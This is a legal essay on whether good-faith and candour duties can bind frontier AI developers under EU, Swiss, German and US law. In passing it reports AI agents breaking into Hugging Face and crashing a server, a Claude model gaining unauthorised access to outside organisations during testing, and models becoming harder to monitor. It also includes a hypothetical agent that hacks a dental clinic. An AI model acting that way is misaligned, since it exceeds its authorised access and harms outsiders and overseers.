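Article 53(3) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to cooperate as necessary with the Commission and national authorities when they use their powers under the Act. This is the closest the Act comes to a general duty of good faith towards a regulator. Unlike the Swiss and Italian provisions, it comes with an enforcement system that includes fines.

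It is uncertain how much the duty to cooperate in article 53(3) adds to a developer's specific duties. Suppose the AI Office asks a developer about the security of its agents, and the developer knows of a relevant failure that none of the questions fully covers. On a broad reading, the developer should mention the failure, because the AI Office cannot do its job otherwise. On a narrow reading, the developer only has to answer what the AI Office asks. The broad reading fits *Orkem* better, since the company in that case had to supply what it knew about the whole subject of the investigation. But the words "as necessary" in article 53(3) give some support to the narrow reading, and the courts have not yet had to decide between the two.

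The power to request information in article 91 is more definite. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must then supply the information. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* confirms that the provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

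The ban on incomplete answers already requires some of what good faith would require. A developer that truthfully described its released model but omitted a more capable unreleased one that the question also covered would be giving an incomplete answer. If the question covered only released models, the same answer would be complete, and the developer could comply with article 91 without mentioning the other model.

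Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself to check compliance or investigate systemic risks (European Commission, *Article 92*). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and for all the access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the tests, and it may have to switch off logging so that it cannot see what the Commission is testing.

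An evaluation of this kind reduces the need for candour, because the Commission can examine the model without relying on the company's account of it. It also avoids most of the self-incrimination problem, since the evidence comes from the model rather than from the company's admissions. The Commission still has to know which model to request and what to look for, and it needs enough skilled staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported the number working on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect.

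The implementing regulation also places duties on the Commission. It must specify the access it wants, protect business secrets, and give the company access to the evidence for its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply to them. The reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading". The Commission can reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information, so here too a company can count on the outcome only if it was candid. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) contains no clause on self-incrimination. A company that objected to a question on that ground would have to rely on *Orkem* and the general rights of defence.

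### How the EU has used these powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* called informal "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice and reserved the formal powers for cases where dialogue was not enough. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced two other ways for the Commission to get information, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models.

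The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The new letters were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and only a formal decision compels it to reply. Article 91 of the AI Act does not offer that choice, so the title could mislead a company used to competition cases.

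These requests were part of a broad survey. By 1 September the Commission had written to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which says they covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

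Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said of the two companies that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall models.

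OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Neither the documents nor the replies are public. The AI Office had to use its power to compel, perhaps because the companies had held back, or perhaps because it wanted answers they had no reason to expect it would need.

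Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

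In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. A Commission spokesperson, however, said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By that account, the Commission had used article 91 but not yet article 92. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

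The Commission may not have been entitled to insist on answers about these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, articles 53(3) and 91 may not cover the incidents, and the companies could lawfully decline to discuss them. An independent duty of good faith would be useful in that situation, but EU law does not currently impose one on companies. The treaties require "sincere cooperation" only between the EU and its member states.

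### Good faith as protection for the company

EU policy on AI uses the words "good faith" mostly to protect people from adverse consequences. One example concerns the Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code was published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before those providers' duties began to apply, and companies could not carry out all of it at once. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office promised that if new signatories were late with some measures, it would "consider them to act in good faith" and help them comply, rather than assume they had broken their commitments.

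The AI Office presumes that a company honestly intends to finish implementing its commitments. This presumption concerns the company's attitude, so it is closer to subjective than to objective good faith. The AI Office does not say what a signatory must do to keep the benefit of the presumption, such as listing the measures it has not yet implemented. A company that quietly let a commitment lapse could try to rely on the AI Office's statement later, but it would probably fail. The AI Office promised only that it would "not necessarily" find a breach, and only for the period immediately after signing. That is well short of the precise and unconditional assurance that EU courts require.

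The AI Office also expects to send more requests for information to providers that do not sign, because it understands less about how they comply. In return for fewer requests, signatories accept fairly demanding disclosure duties. For instance, they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The arrangement resembles an *Obliegenheit* in that nobody has to sign, but a company that signs and is open about its methods can expect an easier relationship with its regulator.

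The Code's reference to good faith protects outsiders. Signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models in good faith, provided they handle sensitive data responsibly and follow disclosure rules.

The other main example is article 57(12) of the AI Act, on regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a national authority's guidance. The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others, but authorities may not fine it for infringing the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

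Article 57(12) protects a company from fines only if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Suppose an authority advises a start-up to test its medical assistant on the records of adult patients. The start-up knows that hospitals will also use the product for children, but does not say so. It follows the advice exactly, and the product later proves unsafe for children. A court could reasonably find that the start-up had not followed the guidance in good faith, because it knew the authority had based its advice on a misunderstanding of how the product would be used. The start-up would then lose its protection from fines. Article 57(12) may therefore encourage candour without directly requiring it.

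However, its reach is limited. Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox. Sandboxes are also for AI systems, meaning particular applications, so they would do little for a frontier developer worried about its duties for the underlying model.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's 2025 law on promoting the development and use of AI took full effect that September. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or provide AI products and services to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments adopt. The law sets no penalty for a business that refuses, but the government may study cases in which improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, and may give businesses guidance and advice.

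Japanese companies have a reputation for following official guidance even when it is not binding, so the duty may have some effect in practice. But officials cannot easily pressure a company that declines, because Japan's Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with guidance voluntary and forbids them to treat anyone unfavourably for not following it. The duty is therefore weaker than a German *Obliegenheit*, under which an uncooperative party risks losing something. It also depends on the government having measures to cooperate with, so a developer that discovered a dangerous capability would not clearly have to report it under article 7 unless one of those measures called for such reports.

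Duties with little force are common outside the EU. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found were in binding law, and only the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. Many of the other jurisdictions had set up bodies to test AI, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on their findings.

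## Can members of the public rely on good faith?

Members of the public mostly cannot rely on good faith, because it usually creates duties only between parties with a special relationship. Someone whose local hospital goes offline in a cyberattack has probably never dealt with the company that trained the AI model used in it. The subcontractor in *Bail* could rely on good faith without a contract, but only because the tender documents had provided for subcontractors.

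Good faith asks for more than avoiding injury, including openness, so Swiss courts reserve it for people who have in some way chosen to deal with each other. As Burg and von der Crone (2010) explain in *Vertrauenshaftung im Konzern*, this requirement separates liability for betrayed trust from ordinary tort, which mostly concerns people who meet by accident, such as a driver and a pedestrian. Some Swiss scholars would treat any breach of good faith as unlawful in itself, allowing strangers to sue for it in tort. The prevailing view is against this, understandably, since a company might then owe candour to anyone its decisions could affect.

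Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework promising that outside experts will test each new model's hacking ability before the company lets it act on the internet. The company falls behind schedule, skips the tests for one model and tells nobody. An agent built on that model later breaks into a dental clinic's computers, and the dentist loses €20,000 of income while the clinic is closed. She has never used the developer's products or read its framework. She might have an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product, but the broken promise would be at most evidence for it. Good faith would add something only if the promise itself gave her rights.

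### *Swissair* and invited trust

In 1987 a Swissair holding company founded a subsidiary, IGR, to offer luxury accommodation near golf courses. Members paid up to 90,000 francs in advance for forty years of use. IGR pointed out in its brochures that the Swissair name appeared beneath its own, and that Swissair naturally stood behind it.

A company called Wibru joined in December 1988 and paid the full 90,000 francs. That month IGR boasted in its newsletter of an overwhelming response from 58 countries, although far fewer people had joined than it had hoped. The following April, IGR told members that it planned to join another group, Euroactividade. It praised the wider choice this would bring but did not say why Swissair was really pulling out. In March 1990 IGR cancelled the memberships and promised refunds with interest, but it went bankrupt without paying Wibru.

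Wibru sued the Swissair company and lost in the Zurich commercial court. In 1994 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court partly allowed its appeal and sent the case back (BGE 120 II 331). The judges agreed that Swissair had never guaranteed IGR's debts, since nobody could reasonably read an advertising slogan as a guarantee. But they reasoned that contract negotiations are one example of a wider kind of special relationship. A parent company can enter a similar relationship with a subsidiary's customers if its statements lead them to trust it, and good faith then obliges it to protect and inform them.

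The court found a fairly narrow breach. Swissair had lent IGR 50 million francs, and Wibru had not shown that this was too little. The members bore the risk that too few people would join. But they could expect a business marketed using Swissair's name to be honest about how it was doing, and IGR's messages had kept them from making an informed decision about whether to stay. Swissair did not deny knowing about the messages, so it should have made IGR correct them or informed the members itself.

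This looks promising for the dentist, because the brochures went to potential customers generally, much as a safety framework does, and Swissair was at fault for staying silent after the facts had changed. However, the court warned that it would not protect people who were merely careless or gullible.

### How later rulings narrowed *Swissair*

In 1998 a music company relied on letterhead describing its supplier as a member of the Telecolumbus group. The court held that such a general reference was not a specific promise, and that only sufficiently concrete and definite expectations deserve protection. Many public statements by AI developers, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, would fail this test because they are too general. A promise of outside testing before release is concrete enough to pass.

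Another set of rulings, which Burg and von der Crone trace through 2010, concerns who may rely on a company's statement. The company need not have dealt with the claimant directly, but it must have made the statement deliberately, and a chance collision between two parties is not enough. Burg and von der Crone add that it must be foreseeable that a specific person or defined group will learn of the statement, because otherwise the company would be liable to everybody. The claimant must also have known of the statement and acted on it. In the 2010 case, several banks sued over a loan with some 97 million francs unpaid, citing a memorandum that praised the borrower's parent company. The memorandum was written after the loan was made, so it could not have persuaded them to lend.

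The strictest condition came from a 2007 case in which a subcontractor said the canton of Uri had promised to cover higher wages for its workers. The court replied that the subcontractor should have put the promise in a contract. It would protect trust in a voluntary promise only in exceptional cases, such as when an imbalance of power made a contract impossible and the claimant could not reasonably be expected to give up the deal. In 2010 the court confirmed that both conditions must be met. Burg and von der Crone doubt that Wibru could have met them, since it could have declined to join.

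The dentist's claim fails for lack of reliance. She did not know about the framework, so she cannot have acted on it. She also came across the agent by chance, and the court excludes such encounters.

Her position is somewhat better if she read the framework and chose the developer's scheduling assistant because of it. She is not a professional lender, and Burg and von der Crone infer from the 2010 judgment that inexperienced people may rely more readily on informal statements. She also could not realistically have negotiated a testing clause with a frontier developer. But she could have bought another product or kept her paper diary, so forgoing the purchase was probably a reasonable option. She would also have trouble with causation, because her decision to buy the assistant had nothing to do with the break-in unless the agent got in through it.

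One Swiss case is a closer analogy to a safety framework than any of the cases about corporate groups. A wrestling federation changed its selection procedure three weeks before the world championships, after athletes had already qualified under the old one. The court held the federation to its published procedure and based the special relationship on its monopoly over selection. But according to Burg and von der Crone, the federation could have avoided the problem by announcing before the qualifiers that the rules might still change. An AI developer can likewise reserve the right to revise its framework. That should protect the developer if it revises the framework openly, but is unlikely to if it secretly ignores the current version.

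### Volkswagen and the deceived authority

Under section 826 of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals must pay for the damage, including purely financial loss, even if the two had no special relationship. This standard is much harder to breach than good faith, but the Volkswagen cases show that by deceiving a regulator, a company can also wrong people it has never dealt with.

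Volkswagen's diesel engines contained software that detected when a car was on an emissions test bench. According to the Bundesgerichtshof (2021), the engine recirculated more exhaust gas during the test, so it met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides there but not in normal driving. The car types had received official approval based on such tests. After American regulators exposed the software in September 2015, the German approval authority classified it as an unlawful defeat device and ordered Volkswagen to remove it.

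The leading case concerned a man who bought a used Volkswagen Sharan from a dealer for €31,490 in January 2014. He had no contract with Volkswagen, and by the time such scandals emerge it is often too late to sue the seller. *„Abgasskandal“-Entscheidungen des BGH* (2020), an editorial in a German business-law journal, notes that buyers therefore usually sued the manufacturer in tort. ACE (2020), a German motoring club, reports that the lower courts disagreed, so whether buyers won depended on where they sued. This buyer lost in Bad Kreuznach and largely won on appeal in Koblenz.

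In May 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof upheld most of his award (VI ZR 252/19). It found that Volkswagen had systematically deceived the authority for years to save money, and had sold a very large number of cars under the resulting approvals. Buyers assume that an approved car is legal, and Volkswagen had exploited that trust. The court considered this conduct as bad as lying to the buyers directly.

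The buyer did not have to show that he had read any statement by Volkswagen, or even thought about emissions. The courts inferred from ordinary experience that nobody would knowingly pay full price for a car that the authorities might take off the road. This is far more generous than the Swiss test, because it was enough that the buyer relied on a working approval system.

It was less obvious that the buyer had suffered a loss, since the car drove well. *Das erste Grundsatzurteil des Bundesgerichtshofs im »Dieselgate«-Komplex* (Kiehne and Lieberknecht, 2020) lists this among the main questions in the case, along with whether the buyer had to account for his use of the car. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that an unwanted contract can itself be a loss if the purchase is not fully fit for the buyer's purposes. People in general must also regard the purchase as unreasonable, so the buyer's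 own regret is not enough. He could return the car and recover the price, less the value of his driving, which left him about €25,600. That deduction grew with every kilometre, so buyers who kept driving during a long lawsuit could end up with little.

The buyer could not know who inside Volkswagen had approved the software. He had enough evidence to suggest that senior managers knew, and the court expected Volkswagen to explain what had happened. Volkswagen did not give an adequate explanation, so the court treated the buyer's account as admitted. An outsider suing an AI developer would need the court to apply the same approach, because only the company knows who decided to skip a test.

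Two 2021 rulings by the Bundesgerichtshof limited the scope of section 826. *Vorsätzliche sittenwidrige Schädigung des Käufers eines Diesel-Neufahrzeugs* (2021), which concerned software that reduced emissions control at certain temperatures, held that fitting an unlawful device is not automatically immoral. The people responsible must at least have known that it might be unlawful and accepted that possibility. *Vorsätzliche sittenwidrige Schädigung im Rahmen des Abgasskandals* (2021) held that judges must consider everything the company did up to the moment the buyer bringing the claim suffered a loss. Volkswagen had disclosed the problem publicly in September 2015, and people who bought its older diesels after that generally lost their cases. This gives an AI developer a practical reason to admit a departure from its framework before anyone is hurt.

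### Negligence and the 5 to 15 percent

At first the court refused to let buyers recover for mere negligence, because it thought the rules on type approval did not exist to protect people from unwanted contracts. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in March 2023, holding that those rules also protect the individual buyer. Manufacturers must issue a certificate with each car stating that the car meets the legal requirements, and the buyer is entitled to rely on it.

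In June 2023 the Bundesgerichtshof (2023) changed its position (VIa ZR 335/21), and a buyer can now claim the difference between the price and what the car was really worth, given the risk that the authorities might ban it. The claim rests on section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which covers breaches of statutes meant to protect the claimant, and it requires only negligence. Courts estimate the difference at 5 to 15 percent of the price, or roughly €1,575 to €4,725 for the €31,490 Sharan. The buyer keeps the car, but if its remaining value and the benefit of using it together exceed what it was worth at purchase, the surplus reduces the claim, sometimes to nothing.

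At least one lower court declined to follow the ruling, arguing that a small cash payment did not serve the main purpose of the approval rules. But the highest court has kept to it, holding again in April 2026 that these provisions protect buyers against loss from a car that does not match its certificate (Bundesgerichtshof 2026).

### The dentist under German law

If the developer also falsely told the EU's AI Office that it had carried out every test in its framework, it deceived an authority, and section 826 does not require the dentist to have known about that. Her loss is also easier to prove than the car buyer's, because she can point to a week of cancelled appointments. People whose systems the agent probed without getting in ran the same risk but have no loss to claim for.

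The dentist would have serious difficulty proving intent. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to cheat, and every car the company sold put a buyer in the same position, but a manager who skips a test usually hopes that nothing will go wrong. The dentist would have to show that the people responsible foresaw harm to outsiders and accepted it, perhaps with an email warning that the model had already escaped from a test environment. If they honestly believed the model was safe, they were at most negligent.

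She would then have to prove causation, by showing that the promised tests would have revealed the danger and that the company would have acted on the result. If she relies on the lie to the AI Office, she must also show that the office would have intervened in time had it known the truth. The car buyer had much less to prove, because Volkswagen could not have sold the car without approval. A general-purpose model needs no approval in the EU, so the developer can argue that the model would have been running no matter what the company told the regulator.

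The negligence route is also doubtful because no court has yet decided whether the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models protect individuals in the way section 823(2) requires. German law generally requires a statute that protects particular people as well as the public, but the Act addresses systemic risks, which it defines partly by their effects on public health, safety and society as a whole. A general-purpose model also doesn't come with a certificate of conformity, as a car does. The Act requires a similar declaration for high-risk AI systems, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic system could have a better argument than the dentist.

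In the Volkswagen litigation, damages went to buyers, who had paid for cars they would not otherwise have bought. The rulings gave nothing to people who had breathed the extra nitrogen oxides. Members of the public affected by an AI developer's conduct are in a position closer to that of the second group.

### OpenAI's promises to California

A public authority can bargain for promises that an ordinary person could not obtain. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have opposed the reorganisation. On 27 October 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, on terms set out in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

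Under the safety terms, the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when they deal with safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards for a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

The memorandum does not mention good faith, but parts of it work as a duty of candour. Bonta's consent depended on OpenAI having omitted no fact material to his review. He stated that he was "expressly and solely relying upon" OpenAI's information and representations, which the company had said were accurate in all material respects. OpenAI must also give at least 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a change of control, and include all the material facts. If it leaves any out, the notice does not count as filed. This penalises omissions without a fine, because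 OpenAI cannot properly go ahead until it gives complete notice.

The material-facts requirement, however, covers only those governance changes. It would not require OpenAI to report that a model had learned to break into computer systems. The closest thing to a general duty to disclose is OpenAI's promise to meet regularly with the Attorney General's office and give it "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". It is debatable how much that promise requires OpenAI to volunteer.

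The good-faith relationship between OpenAI and Bonta is unusually strong because he dropped his objection in reliance on the company's statements, whereas a member of the public who read the same promises in a newspaper did not give up anything by relying on them.

But only the two parties can readily enforce it. The California Attorney General signed on behalf of the people of California, but the terms apply only to the parties, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Delaware obtained similar commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". That includes the dentist, but American charity law generally leaves it to the attorney general to sue on beneficiaries' behalf.

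If the developer in her case were OpenAI, skipping the tests would not by itself breach the memorandum, which does not list the company's safety framework among its promises. The Attorney General would need to show more, such as that directors had put revenue ahead of the mission or that the company had ignored the Safety and Security Committee. If he succeeded, a court would probably order OpenAI to comply rather than to pay the clinic €20,000. He can also use other laws. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, notes that his office had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

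### Has OpenAI kept them?

Outsiders can only partly tell whether a developer is acting in good faith. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's first months under the agreements and found some encouraging evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, had testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back.

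The coalition's main concern was the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The coalition argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and asks whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, and has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

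The review also describes something close to the dentist's case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide when a model is safe to release, called for a review at least once a year and an update before any model reached a critical level of capability. By September 2026 OpenAI had not revised the framework for 17 months, even though it had already classed its Astra model as critical in hacking. In May it had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and EU law. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version, noting that the new document says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older one commits the company to working with outside testers.

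None of this proves a silent departure. OpenAI publicly announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the older framework, and it paused some of its training and testing in the meantime. It could fairly say that it had changed course openly. The coalition answers that a framework meant to prevent incidents should not have to wait for one. That seems right as a matter of safety, but it does not establish a breach of the memorandum.

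The coalition also complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Paul Christiano's appointment soon afterwards, on 9 September, met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but it still faults OpenAI because nearly all the other directors sit on both boards. Neither assessment includes a direct reply from OpenAI on whether it has complied with the memorandum as a whole. The committee's records would settle much of the argument, and the Attorney General is far better placed than the coalition to request them.

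### Developers as fiduciaries

A law could also create the missing relationship by treating developers as fiduciaries of their users. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, by Benjamin Lange of LMU Munich, argues for treating developers this way when people use their AI assistants over long periods. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, and users come to depend on it but cannot check whose interests it serves. Lange argues that these facts are not enough to make the developer a fiduciary, since employers have similar power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest. In Lange's view, it does so by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and invites trust, whatever the terms of service say.

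The developer therefore has four duties. Loyalty forbids it to put keeping people engaged ahead of their welfare, and care requires it to look for harms that users cannot see for themselves. Candour includes giving advance notice of material changes. Good faith, which has a narrower meaning here than in the civil codes, limits the reasons for which a developer may alter an assistant that people already rely on. A developer that makes its assistant argue with users more often because it thinks this is good for them may breach good faith, even if it announces the change and turns out to be right.

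The dependence is real in at least some cases. Lange cites a 2024 study by De Freitas and colleagues on a companion app whose maker changed how the app behaved without telling users. After the change, the share of posts about mental health in the app's user community rose roughly fivefold.

A fiduciary can breach these duties without causing any harm. For example, a trustee who invests trust money in her own business breaches her duty even if the investment pays off. That would make it easier for the dentist to show a breach, but she would still have to prove causation and loss to obtain damages. The proposal is in any case about how developers should organise themselves, for instance through independent reviews and records of why they changed a model. It does not set out a legal claim for individuals.

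Scholars have disputed similar ideas for years. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries, partly because the platforms' business models conflict with their users' interests and partly because the label might replace stronger regulation. Lange tries to avoid these objections by covering only extended relationships and presenting the duties as an addition to regulation. The narrower scope makes the analogy more convincing, but it leaves out people who never use an assistant.

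If the dentist had used the developer's assistant every day for a year, she would have a fair claim to know about changes to it. A skipped test of the model she used would matter to her as a user. But the agent that closed her clinic ran on a different model, for somebody else, so the developer's duties to her as a user would not cover it.

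## Could the standard bind developers based in the United States?

American developers that sell models in Europe are already subject to the AI Act and, under some of their contracts, to European good-faith rules. It is less clear whether a similar duty could develop in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The term "good faith" appears often in American law, but the duty applies only to particular relationships, which do not include the one between a company and the public.

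### The implied covenant

American courts read a covenant of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted with variations, defines good faith as honesty in fact and observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, which combines subjective and objective good faith. The idea probably came partly from Germany. Karl Llewellyn, the Code's chief drafter, had taught in Leipzig, and many scholars think he drew on section 242 of the German Civil Code.

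American judges have applied the implied covenant of good faith much more narrowly than German judges have applied their equivalent. The covenant covers performing and enforcing a contract, but not negotiating one. Delaware courts use it only to fill gaps the parties did not foresee. When the consulting firm Booz Allen bought back its retired partners' shares shortly before a lucrative sale, the Delaware Supreme Court found no breach, because the contract allowed the purchase (*Nemec v. Shrader*, 2010).

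*Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) sets out the traditional American position on silence before a contract. A New Orleans merchant learned that the war with Britain had ended and bought a large quantity of tobacco before the seller heard the news and the price jumped. The Supreme Court held that the merchant had no duty to share what he knew, though he could not mislead the seller. Modern courts are somewhat less tolerant. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats silence as a false statement if one party knows the other is mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract and good faith requires correcting the mistake. An American customer whose supplier hid a model's hacking behaviour could try to use that rule.

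The covenant might also matter for agreements between developers and public authorities. If a court treated OpenAI's memorandum with California's Attorney General as a contract, the covenant would apply to it. OpenAI promised timely information about its operations, and providing only old press releases at every meeting would arguably breach the covenant. But the California Supreme Court held in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000) that the covenant cannot add duties beyond the agreement's terms, so the Attorney General could not use it to demand information on a subject the memorandum doesn't cover.

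Where there is no contract, American law punishes lies to officials far more readily than silence. David Safavian, a senior official at the agency that manages federal property, asked its ethics lawyers whether he could join the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golf trip to Scotland. He did not mention that Abramoff had been asking him about two of the agency's properties. Prosecutors argued that once he chose to speak, he had to disclose all the relevant facts. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, overturned his convictions for concealment because no law specifically required him to volunteer those facts. A second jury later convicted him on other charges, including false statements. The court observed in its 2008 decision that lawyers commonly advise clients to "answer questions truthfully but not to volunteer information". A developer talking to federal officials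 about its models can follow the same advice unless a specific law requires more.

### Directors who never ask

Corporate law imposes a duty of good faith on directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware courts hold that directors act in bad faith if they make no real effort to oversee the company's central risks. The rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a lawsuit against the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million because of illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show bad faith, and warned that shareholders would find this very hard to prove.

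They rarely succeeded until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its products. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers who received bad test results had no procedure for passing them on. The directors answered that Blue Bell had followed federal food rules. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that nominal compliance with those rules did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor safety.

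In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The ruling was based on the board's failure to ask about safety, rather than on Boeing's deception of its regulator. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the complaint alleged that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

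An AI company's board that never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests would be in a similar position. The risk of liability has grown since SB 53 and the AI Act turned some safety practices into legal duties, because Delaware courts are most willing to find bad faith when directors ignore the law. However, a board usually satisfies the test if it sets up a committee, receives reports and reads them, even if it then makes poor decisions.

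*Caremark* helps bad news reach the board, which matters because a company cannot disclose what its leaders have deliberately avoided learning. But it does not require the board to tell anyone outside the company. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, and any damages normally go to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the public's interests, but Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors balance those interests, so the dentist whose clinic closed could not sue on that basis.

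### Insurance and private knowledge

In insurance, the common law does impose a duty to volunteer unfavourable facts. George Carter, the governor of Fort Marlborough, a British trading post on Sumatra, took out a policy in London against the fort's capture by a European enemy. The French captured it in 1760. The underwriter, Charles Boehm, refused to pay because Carter had not disclosed how weak the fort was or that the French might attack. In *Carter v Boehm*, Lord Mansfield said that good faith forbids a party, "by concealing what he privately knows, to draw the other into a bargain". Carter still won, because Boehm could judge the course of the war from London at least as well as Carter could from Sumatra, and he could have asked about the fort.

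The duty Mansfield described covered private facts, but not common knowledge or speculation. That would be a sensible boundary for AI too. A developer would have to volunteer the results of its internal tests, but not published research or its guesses about what models might do in five years.

Mansfield thought the principle applied to contracts generally, but English courts confined its full form mostly to insurance. The Insurance Act 2015 updated it for businesses, which must now disclose material facts in a way that is "reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer". As in the German data-room case, burying a problem in a mass of documents is not enough. Insurers could previously cancel a whole policy over an innocent omission, but under the Act they often have to pay a reduced amount instead. Since 2012, consumers have had a lighter duty, essentially to take reasonable care when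 answering the insurer's questions.

In the United States, the duty of utmost good faith survives mainly in marine insurance and reinsurance. In most states, an AI company that bought ordinary liability cover would only have to answer the insurer's questions honestly. Extending the duty to developers' dealings with American regulators would also require a new sanction, because these regulators have no insurance claim to refuse and, like the AI Office, no general licence to withhold.

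### Canada and England

Canada is the best example of what happens when common-law judges adopt good faith. Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans in Alberta under a contract that renewed automatically unless either side gave notice. The company he sold for wanted to merge his business into a rival's and misled him about its plans. It also appointed the rival to audit its dealers, including Bhasin, and falsely told him that the regulator had required this. It then declined to renew his contract. In *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised good faith as an organising principle of contract law and created a new duty of honest performance. Parties must not lie or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract. Bhasin received $87,000 in damages. The Court added that the new duty did not require parties to disclose information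 or put the other side's interests first.

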